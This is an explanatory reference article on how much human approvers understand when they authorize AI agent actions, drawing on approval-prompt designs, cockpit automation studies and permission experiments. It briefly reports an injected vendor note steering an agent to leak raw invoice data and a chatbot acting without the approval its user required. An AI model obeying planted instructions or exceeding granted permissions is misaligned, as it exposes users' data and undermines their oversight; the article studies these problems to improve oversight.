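# Measuring how much human approvers know when they authorize AI agent actions

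## What is a person deciding when an AI agent asks for approval?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. Like a chatbot, it is built around a language model, but it can run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or operate a web browser instead of only returning text. Because some of these actions delete data, spend money or expose secrets, many agents stop before certain steps and ask a person, the approver, to allow or refuse the next action. The approver decides from an approval prompt, usually a few lines on a screen. The prompt may leave out much of what determines the action's effects, such as the contents of files, the code that a command triggers and the steps the agent took earlier.

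Agents work in a loop. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the model evaluates the user's request, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete. A tool call is one action that the agent asks software to carry out, with its exact arguments, such as the full text of a command or the address and body of an email. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, carries out the calls, enforces the permission rules and pauses the agent until a person answers a request for approval.

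The harness records every step the agent takes, including tool calls and their results, in a trace. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes each message, tool use and result to a text file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A self-report is the model's own written account of what the agent did or is about to do, and it can be wrong.

### One request from start to finish

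Suppose a user keeps a small web application in a folder on a laptop and tells Claude Code to tidy up the project. The agent is in Manual mode, so it asks before editing files or running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). In Claude Code's current default mode, an automated classifier reviews most actions instead, but the human decision is easiest to see in Manual mode.

The agent first looks around. It lists the folder's contents and checks which files belong to Git, the program that many developers use to keep a history of their code. Anthropic lets Claude Code run read-only commands like these without a prompt, so the user has nothing to decide yet. Then the model settles on a single line:

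`git clean -fdx`

The harness stops and shows a prompt. In the layout Anthropic documents, it has a title ("Bash command", after the program that interprets such commands), a short plain-language description, the exact command, a note that the command requires approval, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" above a list of answers. The model writes the description, which here reads "Remove leftover files". The user wanted leftover files gone and picks Yes. The command finishes in under a second, its result goes back to the model, and the agent reports that the project is clean.

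The command deletes files that Git does not track. The letter f lets the deletion proceed, d extends it to whole folders, and x switches off the standard ignore rules, which list files that developers want to keep out of the shared history. According to the Git manual, x allows the command to remove all untracked files. The computer can rebuild most of the files on the ignore list, but the list often includes the file that holds the application's passwords. In this project it also includes a small database of test data that the user spent a week typing in. The manual describes a dry-run option, n, which only shows what the command would delete.

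The database is gone. Git never tracked it, so it has no copy. Claude Code has a rewind function, but Anthropic warns that it restores only edits made with the agent's file-editing tools, not changes made by shell commands.

Nothing in this story clearly malfunctioned. Git worked as its manual describes, the prompt showed the full command, and the user had asked for a tidy project.

The user also had more choices than yes and no. Some Claude Code prompts offer "Yes, and don't ask again". For a shell command, this saves a rule that allows matching commands in later sessions, so one keypress can authorize actions the agent hasn't proposed yet. An approver can also refuse and add a comment. The agent receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working. Refusing with the comment "keep the database" would probably have led to a better command.

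### What the user would have to know

To decide well, the user needed to know the exact action, its effects in this folder at this moment, how those effects related to the original request, and whether anyone could undo them.

The description "Remove leftover files" fits both `git clean -fd` and `git clean -fdx`, but only the second deletes the database. An approver who sees only the description cannot tell which command will run. Similarly, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that people who approve an agent's plan in advance cannot catch an error in the arguments of a later call.

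An approver who sees the exact command may still not know what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project called the Makefile defines what "clean" does, so the same command can remove the build folder in one project and the source code and entire Git history in another. The approver therefore needs to know something about the project and its present state.

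An approver also needs to know what the user asked for. Wu and colleagues observe that deleting a given set of files can be the whole point of one task and a disaster in another, so a list of effects is not enough to decide on. The decision is harder when the relevant facts come from several steps earlier. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Midway through the task, instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is correct, and the file name looks ordinary. An approver can see that the answer should be no only by connecting the attachment to the earlier copying, and both to the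 user's original restriction.

Vague requests make this harder. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, point out that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as labour, because the agent chooses the procedure. They call the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". The request to "tidy up" left the agent to decide what counted as mess, and the approval prompt was the user's only chance to object to that decision.

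A mistaken approval does less harm if the action can be reversed. If the database had been backed up, the user could have approved without understanding the request at all and lost only ten minutes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on permission decisions among software practitioners, recommends that tools make both the consequences of an action and its reversibility clearer. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), on customer-service agents, includes irreversible effects, the amount of money involved and timing among the consequences that an agent should disclose at a decision point. Zhu and Cai write that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the exchange is notification rather than control.

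Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, stress that an agent's user has two roles at once, pursuing their own goal and supervising the system that pursues it for them. Supervising includes judging whether each step is accurate and safe, and foreseeing its possible consequences. The user in the example wanted a tidy folder and had not set out to inspect Git commands.

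### Four gaps between the prompt and the effects

The gap between what an approver takes in and what an action does has several causes. The four categories below are this reference's own way of organizing the evidence. They are not a standard taxonomy, and the works cited here do not use them.

The *display gap* consists of effects that matter to the decision but do not appear on the approval prompt. The user saw `git clean -fdx` but no list of files, so neither the password file nor the database appeared on the screen.

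The *comprehension gap* consists of effects that do appear on the prompt but that the approver does not read or understand. The prompt displayed the x, but a user could have skipped the line or mistaken x for a harmless option.

The *decision gap* consists of effects that the approver understood to be unwanted but approved anyway. For example, a user might know that an action will delete a database they would rather keep, but approve it after answering fourteen prompts that morning and with a demonstration in ten minutes. There is no decision gap if the user considers the database worthless and approves its deletion.

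The *timing gap* covers changes between the moment the information was gathered and the moment the action runs. Suppose the agent had done a dry run first and the prompt had listed its output, three temporary files. While the user is at lunch, another program writes a folder of results into the project. The user comes back, reads a list that was accurate when it was made, approves, and loses the results. Programmers call this general problem "time of check to time of use". MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as a program checking the state of a resource that can then change before the program uses it, in a way that invalidates the check. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents that validate a file or a response from an online service and act on it after it has changed. Human approval lengthens the gap because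 the check also includes the person's reading of the prompt, which is slow.

A single line of text can involve both a display gap and a comprehension problem. An expert who sees `git clean -fdx` can tell from the `x` that the command will delete ignored files. If a novice can't tell this, the problem is comprehension. But even an expert can't tell from the command that one of those files holds a week's work, so that missing fact is part of the display gap.

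Approvers also know things that aren't in the prompt. This user might have remembered the database and thought to ask about it. Because approvers' knowledge of their own project can make up for details missing from the prompt, the size of the display gap alone doesn't show how much they don't know. Finding that out also requires asking them.

### Why the gaps need separate measurements

Four users, one for each gap, could each approve a deletion they later regret. Their traces could look much the same, with a proposed command, a Yes and some missing files, but the remedies would have little in common. A list of files would protect the user who had no way to know that the deletion included a database. It wouldn't help the user who answers without reading, and the longer prompt might make that user even less likely to read. The user with the demonstration would need fewer interruptions or a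 reason to pause. For the user back from lunch, the software would need to check the folder again before running the command.

The evidence differs too. An investigator can estimate the display gap with no approver present, by running the command in a copy of the project and comparing the effects with the text of the prompt. Comprehension requires questions to people about what they saw. To find a decision gap, one must know what a person understood and wanted as well as what they answered, and a timing gap only shows up in a comparison of the project at two moments. A single figure for "bad approvals" mixes all of these. (How to combine the separate measurements into a whole is a further problem.)

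Passi and Singh also divide oversight into four conditions: knowledge of what a system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, they argue, so a pause button is of no use to a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues that a "human in the loop", a person who supervises an automated process, provides no meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or arrive after the change that mattered. These are separate problems, and fixing one does not fix the other.

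*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) attributes what users can know, see, stop and undo to how a company deploys an agent, rather than to the model alone. Giving the same model a different prompt, or adding a dry run before each deletion, would change how much approvers know, so any measurement of their knowledge describes a particular set-up.

### Knowing enough

An approver does not need to know everything an action does. Even a simple command incidentally touches many files, and Wu and colleagues note that a complete record of one command's interactions with the operating system can run to tens of kilobytes of text, most of it irrelevant. Showing the approver all of it would nominally close the display gap but create a large comprehension gap. Zhu and Cai describe the same problem across whole sessions, where a person who sees hundreds of tool calls may miss the one that matters.

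The useful standard is decision-relevant context, which means any fact that could change the approver's answer, whether from yes to no or from yes to "yes, but leave that file alone". Suppose `git clean -fdx` would delete 4,000 cached files and one database. The approver needs to know the name of the database, because it could change the answer, but not the names of the cached files. Similarly, Passi and Singh recommend that agent builders aim for "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency.

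The standard is harder to apply than it sounds. Whether a fact is relevant depends on the request. Deleting the build folder, for example, does not matter to most users, but it matters a lot to someone about to demonstrate the program. Relevance also depends on what the approver already knows, and some facts matter only in combination. In the invoice example, an approver would be troubled only if they remembered the restriction to summary totals and also knew from the origin of report.csv that it was not a summary. A test that checked one fact at a time could wrongly discard both as irrelevant.

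A person or program also has to choose the relevant facts before the approver sees them, and the approver can't easily notice a bad choice. Wu and colleagues propose a fixed rule for an automated reviewer, a program that decides in a person's place. Under this rule, the command runs in an isolated copy of the project, and the facts kept are lasting changes to files, attempts to connect to a network, visible output, and reads of passwords and other protected data. Such a rule would have shown the approver that the command deleted the database, but not that the database had taken a week to fill, which only the user knew.

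## What did earlier research on supervising machines find about human consent?

Long before AI agents existed, engineers had to decide how much control to give people over machines such as autopilots and automated power stations. Psychologists ran experiments over several decades on the people in charge of these machines. They use the term supervisory control for an arrangement in which a person sets goals and monitors while a machine acts. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, lists five jobs that remain for the person, based on the work of the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The supervisor plans what should happen, teaches the machine by giving it instructions, monitors what it does, intervenes if necessary and learns from the experience for next time.

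The user with the untidy folder did all five jobs, and the trouble began well before the prompt appeared. "Tidy up the project" was too vague to teach the agent what to do, so the user had to make up for it by monitoring. Olson observes that automation changed the kind of mistake pilots make. They make fewer wrong control inputs, because the machine now does most of the controlling, but they more often fail to intervene when they should. Carelessly answering Yes to a prompt is also a failure to intervene, even though the user presses a key.

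### Consent and veto

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of how much a machine does on its own. The best-known version has ten steps. At the bottom the person does everything, and at the top the computer decides everything and ignores the person. At step five the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At step six it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. Aviation researchers call the approval arrangement "management by consent" and the veto arrangement "management by exception".

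Claude Code's Manual mode is at step five, where a proposed action runs only if the user consents. At step six, it would run unless the user vetoed it before a timer ran out. If the user were at lunch when the agent proposed `git clean -fdx`, the command would not run under the consent rule, but under the veto rule it would run and delete the database.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* compared the two arrangements in an experiment where people identified targets in pictures from drones. It reports better performance, less stress and a lower workload under consent and veto than in the modes that left more of the work to the person. Stress was slightly higher under veto than under consent. One participant wrote of the veto mode, "I did not like not having any control and just reviewing."

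People like to be asked, then. Whether they know what they are agreeing to is a separate matter.

### Pilots who approved the wrong thing

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied consent to automated actions with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic controllers' instructions on route and altitude. The aircraft's automated systems proposed goals and actions, and the pilot could disallow them. Each descent contained a different conflict that an informed pilot would have wanted to stop. The researchers also examined the effects of time pressure and display design.

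The conflicts were of two types that *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) had already defined. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It might break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, like an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or carries it out in an unexpected way.

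The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the machine proceed. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson's report gives a good example of automation that does too much. When a pilot enters a different landing runway, some flight management computers delete all the altitude restrictions stored for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means a new approach, but if the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the aircraft to respect those restrictions. Pilots don't expect the deletion, so they often don't check for it. In the same way, `git clean -fdx` unexpectedly deletes the database.

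According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits no longer scan all their instruments. They look at particular displays to confirm that what they expect is happening. This works reasonably well for noticing that an expected action hasn't happened, but it makes extra actions hard to notice. A user who opens the folder, sees that the temporary files are gone and closes it again is monitoring in the same way.

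Poor displays made errors harder to catch. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study, apparently the same experiment, in which nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the page with the information needed to detect an error still missed it. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. These pilots had a comprehension gap, because the facts were on the screen. Pilots who never opened the page had something closer to a display gap.

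More experienced pilots were not always better at detecting inappropriate behaviour by the automation. Those with 600 to 1,500 hours in the aircraft were the least likely to detect it. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet flown enough to replace it. The dissertation behind this work, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), also links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation. The second link is surprising, because one would expect suspicious pilots to look harder. Perhaps they had used the automation less and were less familiar with how it behaved.

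Thirty pilots is a small group, and they faced a conflict on every descent, far more often than airline pilots do. If anything, the frequent conflicts make the result more worrying, because eight problems in eight flights should put people on guard.

### How to find out what an approver knows

When a pilot misses a conflict, researchers know that the pilot lacked some piece of knowledge, but not which piece. To describe what was missing, human-factors researchers use the idea of situation awareness. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels. A person perceives the relevant facts, comprehends what they mean, and projects what will happen next. The user might perceive the x in `git clean -fdx`, comprehend that it extends the deletion to ignored files, and foresee that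 the week's typing will be lost. A person can succeed at one level and fail at the next.

The best-known objective measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The researcher freezes the task without warning, blanks the screen, asks questions about the situation and scores the answers against the facts. For the shell command, the freeze would come after the prompt appears and before the user answers it. The questions might be these:

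| Level | Question, with the screen blank | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which letters followed the dash in the command? | f, d and x |
| Comprehension | Would the command delete the test database? | Yes |
| Projection | Could the agent's rewind function bring the database back afterwards? | No |

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, relies on people's own opinion of their awareness. After the task, they rate ten aspects of it from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands of the situation (how unstable, complex and variable it was). Four concern the attention they could supply (alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity), and three concern their understanding (the quantity and quality of the information, and how familiar the situation was). The score is

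SART = U − (D − S)

where U is the sum of the ratings for understanding, D for demands and S for the supply of attention.

A user who has just approved `git clean -fdx` and thinks the task was easy might rate demand at 1, 2 and 1 (total 4), attention at 4, 4, 3 and 6 (total 17), and understanding at 5, 6 and 5 (total 16). The score is 16 − (4 − 17) = 29, on a scale from −14 to 46. The user gets this fairly high score without knowing that the database is gone. Thirteen of the 29 points come from the task having felt easy, and a task also feels easy to someone who hasn't noticed a problem.

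Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, cite a direct comparison in which SAGAT measured how accurate people's knowledge was, while SART tracked their confidence. They also cite evidence that SART's demand and attention ratings overlap with workload measures, and they question whether SART's three parts belong in one score. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, counted 38 measurement tools. It found the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT and similar questioning methods, but noted concerns about their usability.

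Wang and colleagues used SART in their experiment because freezing a very short task disrupts it. This is less of a worry with approval prompts, since the agent has already stopped. A more serious difficulty is that the questions show people what to check. Anyone asked whether a command would delete the database will check before answering the prompt, and will probably check next time too. A researcher can therefore take only one measurement per person that earlier questions haven't influenced, or has to mix the important question in with unimportant ones.

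A wrong answer also has more than one possible cause. In Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, the proceedings of a 1995 conference, Charles Billings distinguishes ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness matches the real situation perfectly. Attainable awareness is what a perfect observer could get from the available information, and actual awareness is what the person has. If actual awareness falls short of attainable awareness, Billings looks for the cause in the training or in how the information is presented. If attainable awareness falls short of the ideal, the operator never had the information in a useful form. For an approval prompt, this second shortfall is roughly the display gap, which the approver can't close by reading more carefully.

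Billings warns against circular explanations. Poor situation awareness can't explain why a user approved a command if the approval is the only evidence of poor awareness. Questions about what the user knows have to be separate from the approval decision.

Good awareness also does not guarantee a good decision. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Wattearachchi and colleagues mention pilots whose awareness improved in a new fighter aircraft but whose mission performance did not, partly because they had not yet adapted their tactics. An approver can likewise answer all three questions above correctly and still authorize an action that should be refused.

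### What monitoring does to the person who monitors

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then leave people with the parts that the designers could not work out how to automate. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes her summary of what remains, which is to monitor the machine or to take over from it. People are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing goes wrong, and they lose the skill to take over because they get no practice. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

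Researchers call the resulting loss of awareness the out-of-the-loop problem. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes laboratory work by Wickens and Kessel in which people removed from control of a system reacted more slowly and less accurately when it failed. Olson reports that pilots knew less about the current state of the aircraft when software automatically loaded the controllers' clearances into the flight computer. They were also less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed, some tried to troubleshoot the autopilot, even though it was working correctly.

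Onnasch and colleagues measured the trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the machine does more within a stage of the work or takes over later stages. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Because few of the experiments reported effect sizes, the researchers ranked the conditions and used Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rank orders that is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher result and −1 if it always goes with a lower one.

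| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped while it worked but hurt when it stopped working. The result for awareness is less certain than the average suggests, since five of the eleven experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

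The harm occurred mainly when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, automation's correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and its correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90, though figures based on at most six experiments deserve some caution. The researchers suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation. Every approval prompt involves automation that chooses actions, since the agent has already chosen the command and the person only accepts or rejects it.

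The figures −0.34 and −0.90 don't predict how often approvers will err, because they come from experiments in which the automation broke down completely and people had to do the job by hand. An approver faces a machine that is running smoothly but proposing the wrong action. This is harder to notice than a breakdown but easier to deal with, because the approver only has to refuse. In a reply to David Kaber, a fellow researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree.

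Some evidence also suggests that people stay more alert when they keep a final decision. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets while pilots kept control over the release of weapons. These pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation. But responding quickly does not show that someone is informed, so the experiment by Olson and Sarter is the better guide to what people know when they consent.

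There is fairly encouraging evidence that a machine can keep people informed by displaying its reasoning. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review of 17 experiments, found an overall trend towards benefits, though results varied considerably between tasks. In six of the experiments, people responded to a machine's proposals, as approvers do. For example, some chose between plans for sending out unmanned vehicles, and others accepted or rejected advice on keeping aircraft apart. Several of these tasks gave participants definite criteria for checking a proposal, such as search time and fuel consumption, which an instruction like "Tidy up the project" does not provide.

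Explanations can also change how readily people agree with a machine, and more agreement helps only when the machine is right. *Designing situation displays to promote conformance to automatic alerts* (2001) tested collision detection during simulated landings on parallel runways. Some displays made the reason for the automatic alerts clear, while others suggested a different basis for judging the danger. Whether the display matched the alerts affected both how well participants detected collisions and how much they agreed with the alerts.

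### From the cockpit to the command line

Failures are rare when people approve a software agent's actions, as they were in the systems studied earlier. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, and Wang and colleagues describe how attention usually drifts during long routine monitoring until a rare hazard suddenly demands all of it. Airport security managers have the same difficulty, so they insert fake threats among the bags. People who use agents are also passive for long stretches, as earlier operators were. An agent may work alone for ten minutes while its user answers email, and the user then needs time to regain the context before the next prompt makes sense.

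Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, expect agents to make supervision even harder. They argue that opaque systems that adapt and delegate work to other agents make it harder for the operator to understand what is going on, so the presence of an operator does not establish that there is oversight. They draw on 240 documented testing practices but did not assess the supervisor's side because that would require experiments with people.

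Time pressure was among the main reasons that pilots missed conflicts, since an aircraft keeps descending while the pilot reads. In contrast, a shell command doesn't run until the user approves it, so they can usually take five minutes to review it, though they may not.

Training differs in the other direction, because the pilots in the consent experiment were qualified on the aircraft, whereas anyone can install a coding agent. This difference matters less for the laboratory evidence as a whole, since the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis were students. Still, Bainbridge's point about investing in the operator has had little effect on coding agents, which people can start using in a minute.

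The range of possible actions matters more. A pilot can learn once that changing the runway deletes the altitude restrictions and be right on every later flight with that software, but a user who learns what `make clean` does in one project may be wrong in the next. Olson argues that people catch surprises by comparing events with their expectations. If so, an approver who cannot form reliable expectations has little to compare events with. Measurement is also harder, because a researcher can use one set of SAGAT questions with every pilot in a cockpit task, but must write new questions and new correct answers for almost every agent request.

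Finally, cockpit automation does not communicate in prose, as language-model agents do. Olson complains that it cannot sense the pilot's goals, explain its own goals or ask about an ambiguous instruction. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, in Colombia, meant to fly to a point called Rozo and entered "R". The computer selected a different radio beacon, about 100 miles away, and turned the aircraft almost right around in mountainous terrain, where it crashed. A language-model agent could have asked which point they meant, and it can also give reasons for a command before anyone approves it.

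But the model that writes the reasons also chose the command. If it has mistaken a database for leftover files, its description will probably repeat the mistake, and the approver will see a description and a command that match but are both wrong. The pilots who received an impossible instruction to descend at least had an altimeter, which measured their height independently of the instruction. For the user of a coding agent, the nearest equivalent is the exact command, if the prompt shows it and the user can read it.

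## What do coding and computer-use agents show on the approval screen?

The shell prompt that Anthropic documents for Claude Code's Manual mode shows the exact command but little else that would have helped an approver prevent the database deletion. It doesn't restate the user's request, show whether the deletion was reversible, or label the short description as the model's wording.

Prompts for file edits are more informative because they show a diff, which lists the lines the agent would add and remove. The approver can see how the file would change but still has to judge how the program would then behave.

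Some information in Claude Code's approval prompts comes from the harness (the software that runs the agent) rather than the model. Users and companies can install hooks, which are small programs that check an agent's actions. When a hook requires confirmation, the prompt shows whether the hook came from the settings, a plugin or a skill (a reusable set of instructions). From this, the approver learns why the prompt appeared but not what the action will do.

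The table compares approval prompts from several products. The coding products include OpenAI's Codex, the code editor Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The others operate a web browser and include Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft. A product may still show information marked "Not checked", and its maker's documentation may well show whether it does.

| Prompt | Exact arguments and destination | Description and its author | Original request and earlier steps | Predicted effects and reversibility |
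|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, shell command | Full command, including any destination it names | Short, by the model | Not in the prompt itself | No |
| Claude Code, file edit | Changed lines | Not checked | Not checked | Changed lines; reversibility not checked |
| Claude Code, plan | Only what the model puts in the plan | The whole plan, by the model | Only what the model puts in the plan | Only what the model puts in the plan |
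| Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| ChatGPT agent mode | No prompt appeared in testing | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| Claude and Gemini browser agents, Magentic-UI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Even a prompt that shows the full command can be hard to use, partly because the user may not understand the command. In a Cursor forum post, *Add "Explain" to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a user asked the company to put an "Explain" button beside the existing choices. The user wanted to know what each part of the command does, why the agent is suggesting it, what success looks like and how it could go wrong.

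### Agents that click

A computer-use agent often has no command to show, because it works by clicking and typing. The screen could show "Click at 640, 410", which includes all the arguments, but that wouldn't help an approver who couldn't see the button. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that a click carries little meaning by itself but can still confirm a destructive operation. A shell command is often easier to audit but usually has more direct power over files and networks.

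In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried ChatGPT's agent mode, which gives the model control of a browser on a remote computer. The agent didn't ask for approval, and they found no way to set permissions for the browser or to approve or deny the agent's actions. It opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed permission to do this.

The researchers tested five products between late May and early June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, Codex, and Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that works on the user's files. For each, they set up a clean environment and, where they could, granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account. They then gave the agent tasks under each available setting and checked what happened after they revoked the permission.

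The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's log marked the request as not requiring approval, and when the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their instructions. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft does little harm, but a user who had chosen "Needs approval" would reasonably think that Claude had not acted if no prompt appeared.

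Claude Cowork had a similar problem with the duration of a permission. When it asked to delete files, a warning wrongly suggested that the permission would end when the user began a new task. The old task kept the permission and could use it again if the user reopened it. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw the permission within the app.

These products change quickly. In October, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps, so the chatbot may no longer behave as it did in June.

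### What one answer covers

A person can approve a single action, a whole plan, every future action of some kind, or a batch of finished work. They can also appoint an automated reviewer to answer requests from then on. What they see depends heavily on which of these they are approving.

Someone who approves a single command can see its arguments but not its place in the agent's plan, so the request to send report.csv in the invoice example could look ordinary. A refusal also applies only to the command shown. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. An approver who answers No might mean "don't read my passwords file" or "don't attempt anything that needs my password", and the study recommends that tools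 let people say which they mean.

A plan shows the order and purpose of the steps but, as Zhu and Cai warned, it doesn't protect against a wrong argument in a later step. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, which the user can rewrite before approving. In most sessions, the agent can't edit the source code until the user approves the plan.

The option a user chooses when approving a plan determines how much they see afterward. With "Yes, manually approve edits", the agent asks for approval before each edit. With "Yes, and use auto mode", Anthropic sends later actions to the automated reviewer, so the user may never see those actions' arguments. Users engage more with plans than with single actions, rejecting 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. But rejection rates alone don't show what users understood.

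Developers also rely on plans when they check finished work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between." Relying on the plan saves a lot of reading, but it works only if the agent followed the plan. Some interviewees complained that agents forgot earlier decisions or went off on tangents.

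A standing rule covers actions that nobody has proposed yet. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, both Codex and Copilot's command-line version distinguish approval of a single action from permission that lasts for a session or longer. Claude Code users can write their own rules. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python program, though users don't see those programs when they write the rule. Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

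Some people prefer to review the work when it is finished. Claude Code's acceptEdits mode lets the agent edit files in the project without asking, and the user reviews the changes afterwards, often as a diff. The user can then see how the edits fit together and what the agent did, instead of a prediction. But acceptEdits also allows common file commands within the project, including `rm`, which deletes files. If the agent used `rm` on the untracked database, a user reviewing Git's diff would see no sign of the deletion.

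### Handing the decision to a program

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March. The mode replaces most prompts with the classifier, a second model. By late November it was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, with some exceptions. Users can also turn it on from an ordinary shell-command prompt. One of the answers approves the command and switches the session to auto mode, so an approver who is tired of prompts can stop most of them with one keypress.

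The classifier gets some facts that the documented prompt for people lacks. Before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work, Anthropic gives the classifier the output of `git status`, which lists changed and untracked files. Anthropic also tells the classifier whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code to a shared repository. There is no obvious reason why the prompt couldn't show people these facts too.

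They might not have saved the database, though. By default, `git status` leaves out ignored files, and the database was on the ignore list, so a reviewer that relied on this output alone would have missed it.

When the classifier allows an action, the user is not asked to approve it. When it blocks one, the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. The user can read the session's history, but by then the allowed actions have run. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

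Codex has a similar automated reviewer, which was off by default when Michael and Roesner tested it. Users could turn it off at any time, but it applied to every tool in the session. They couldn't, for example, have test runs approved automatically and still be prompted before every email.

### Do people write good rules for themselves?

If people could set sensible limits before an agent starts, they would have fewer unfamiliar requests to judge while doing other work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, which involved email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading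 the user's private messages.

The first group answered a prompt for every action. In the second group, a model had already allowed eight actions, and each person decided the other ten, which included all seven excessive ones. People in the third group began by setting four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

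| Result | Prompt for every action (34 people) | Automated review first (44 people) | Own rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Share of prompts for excessive actions that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

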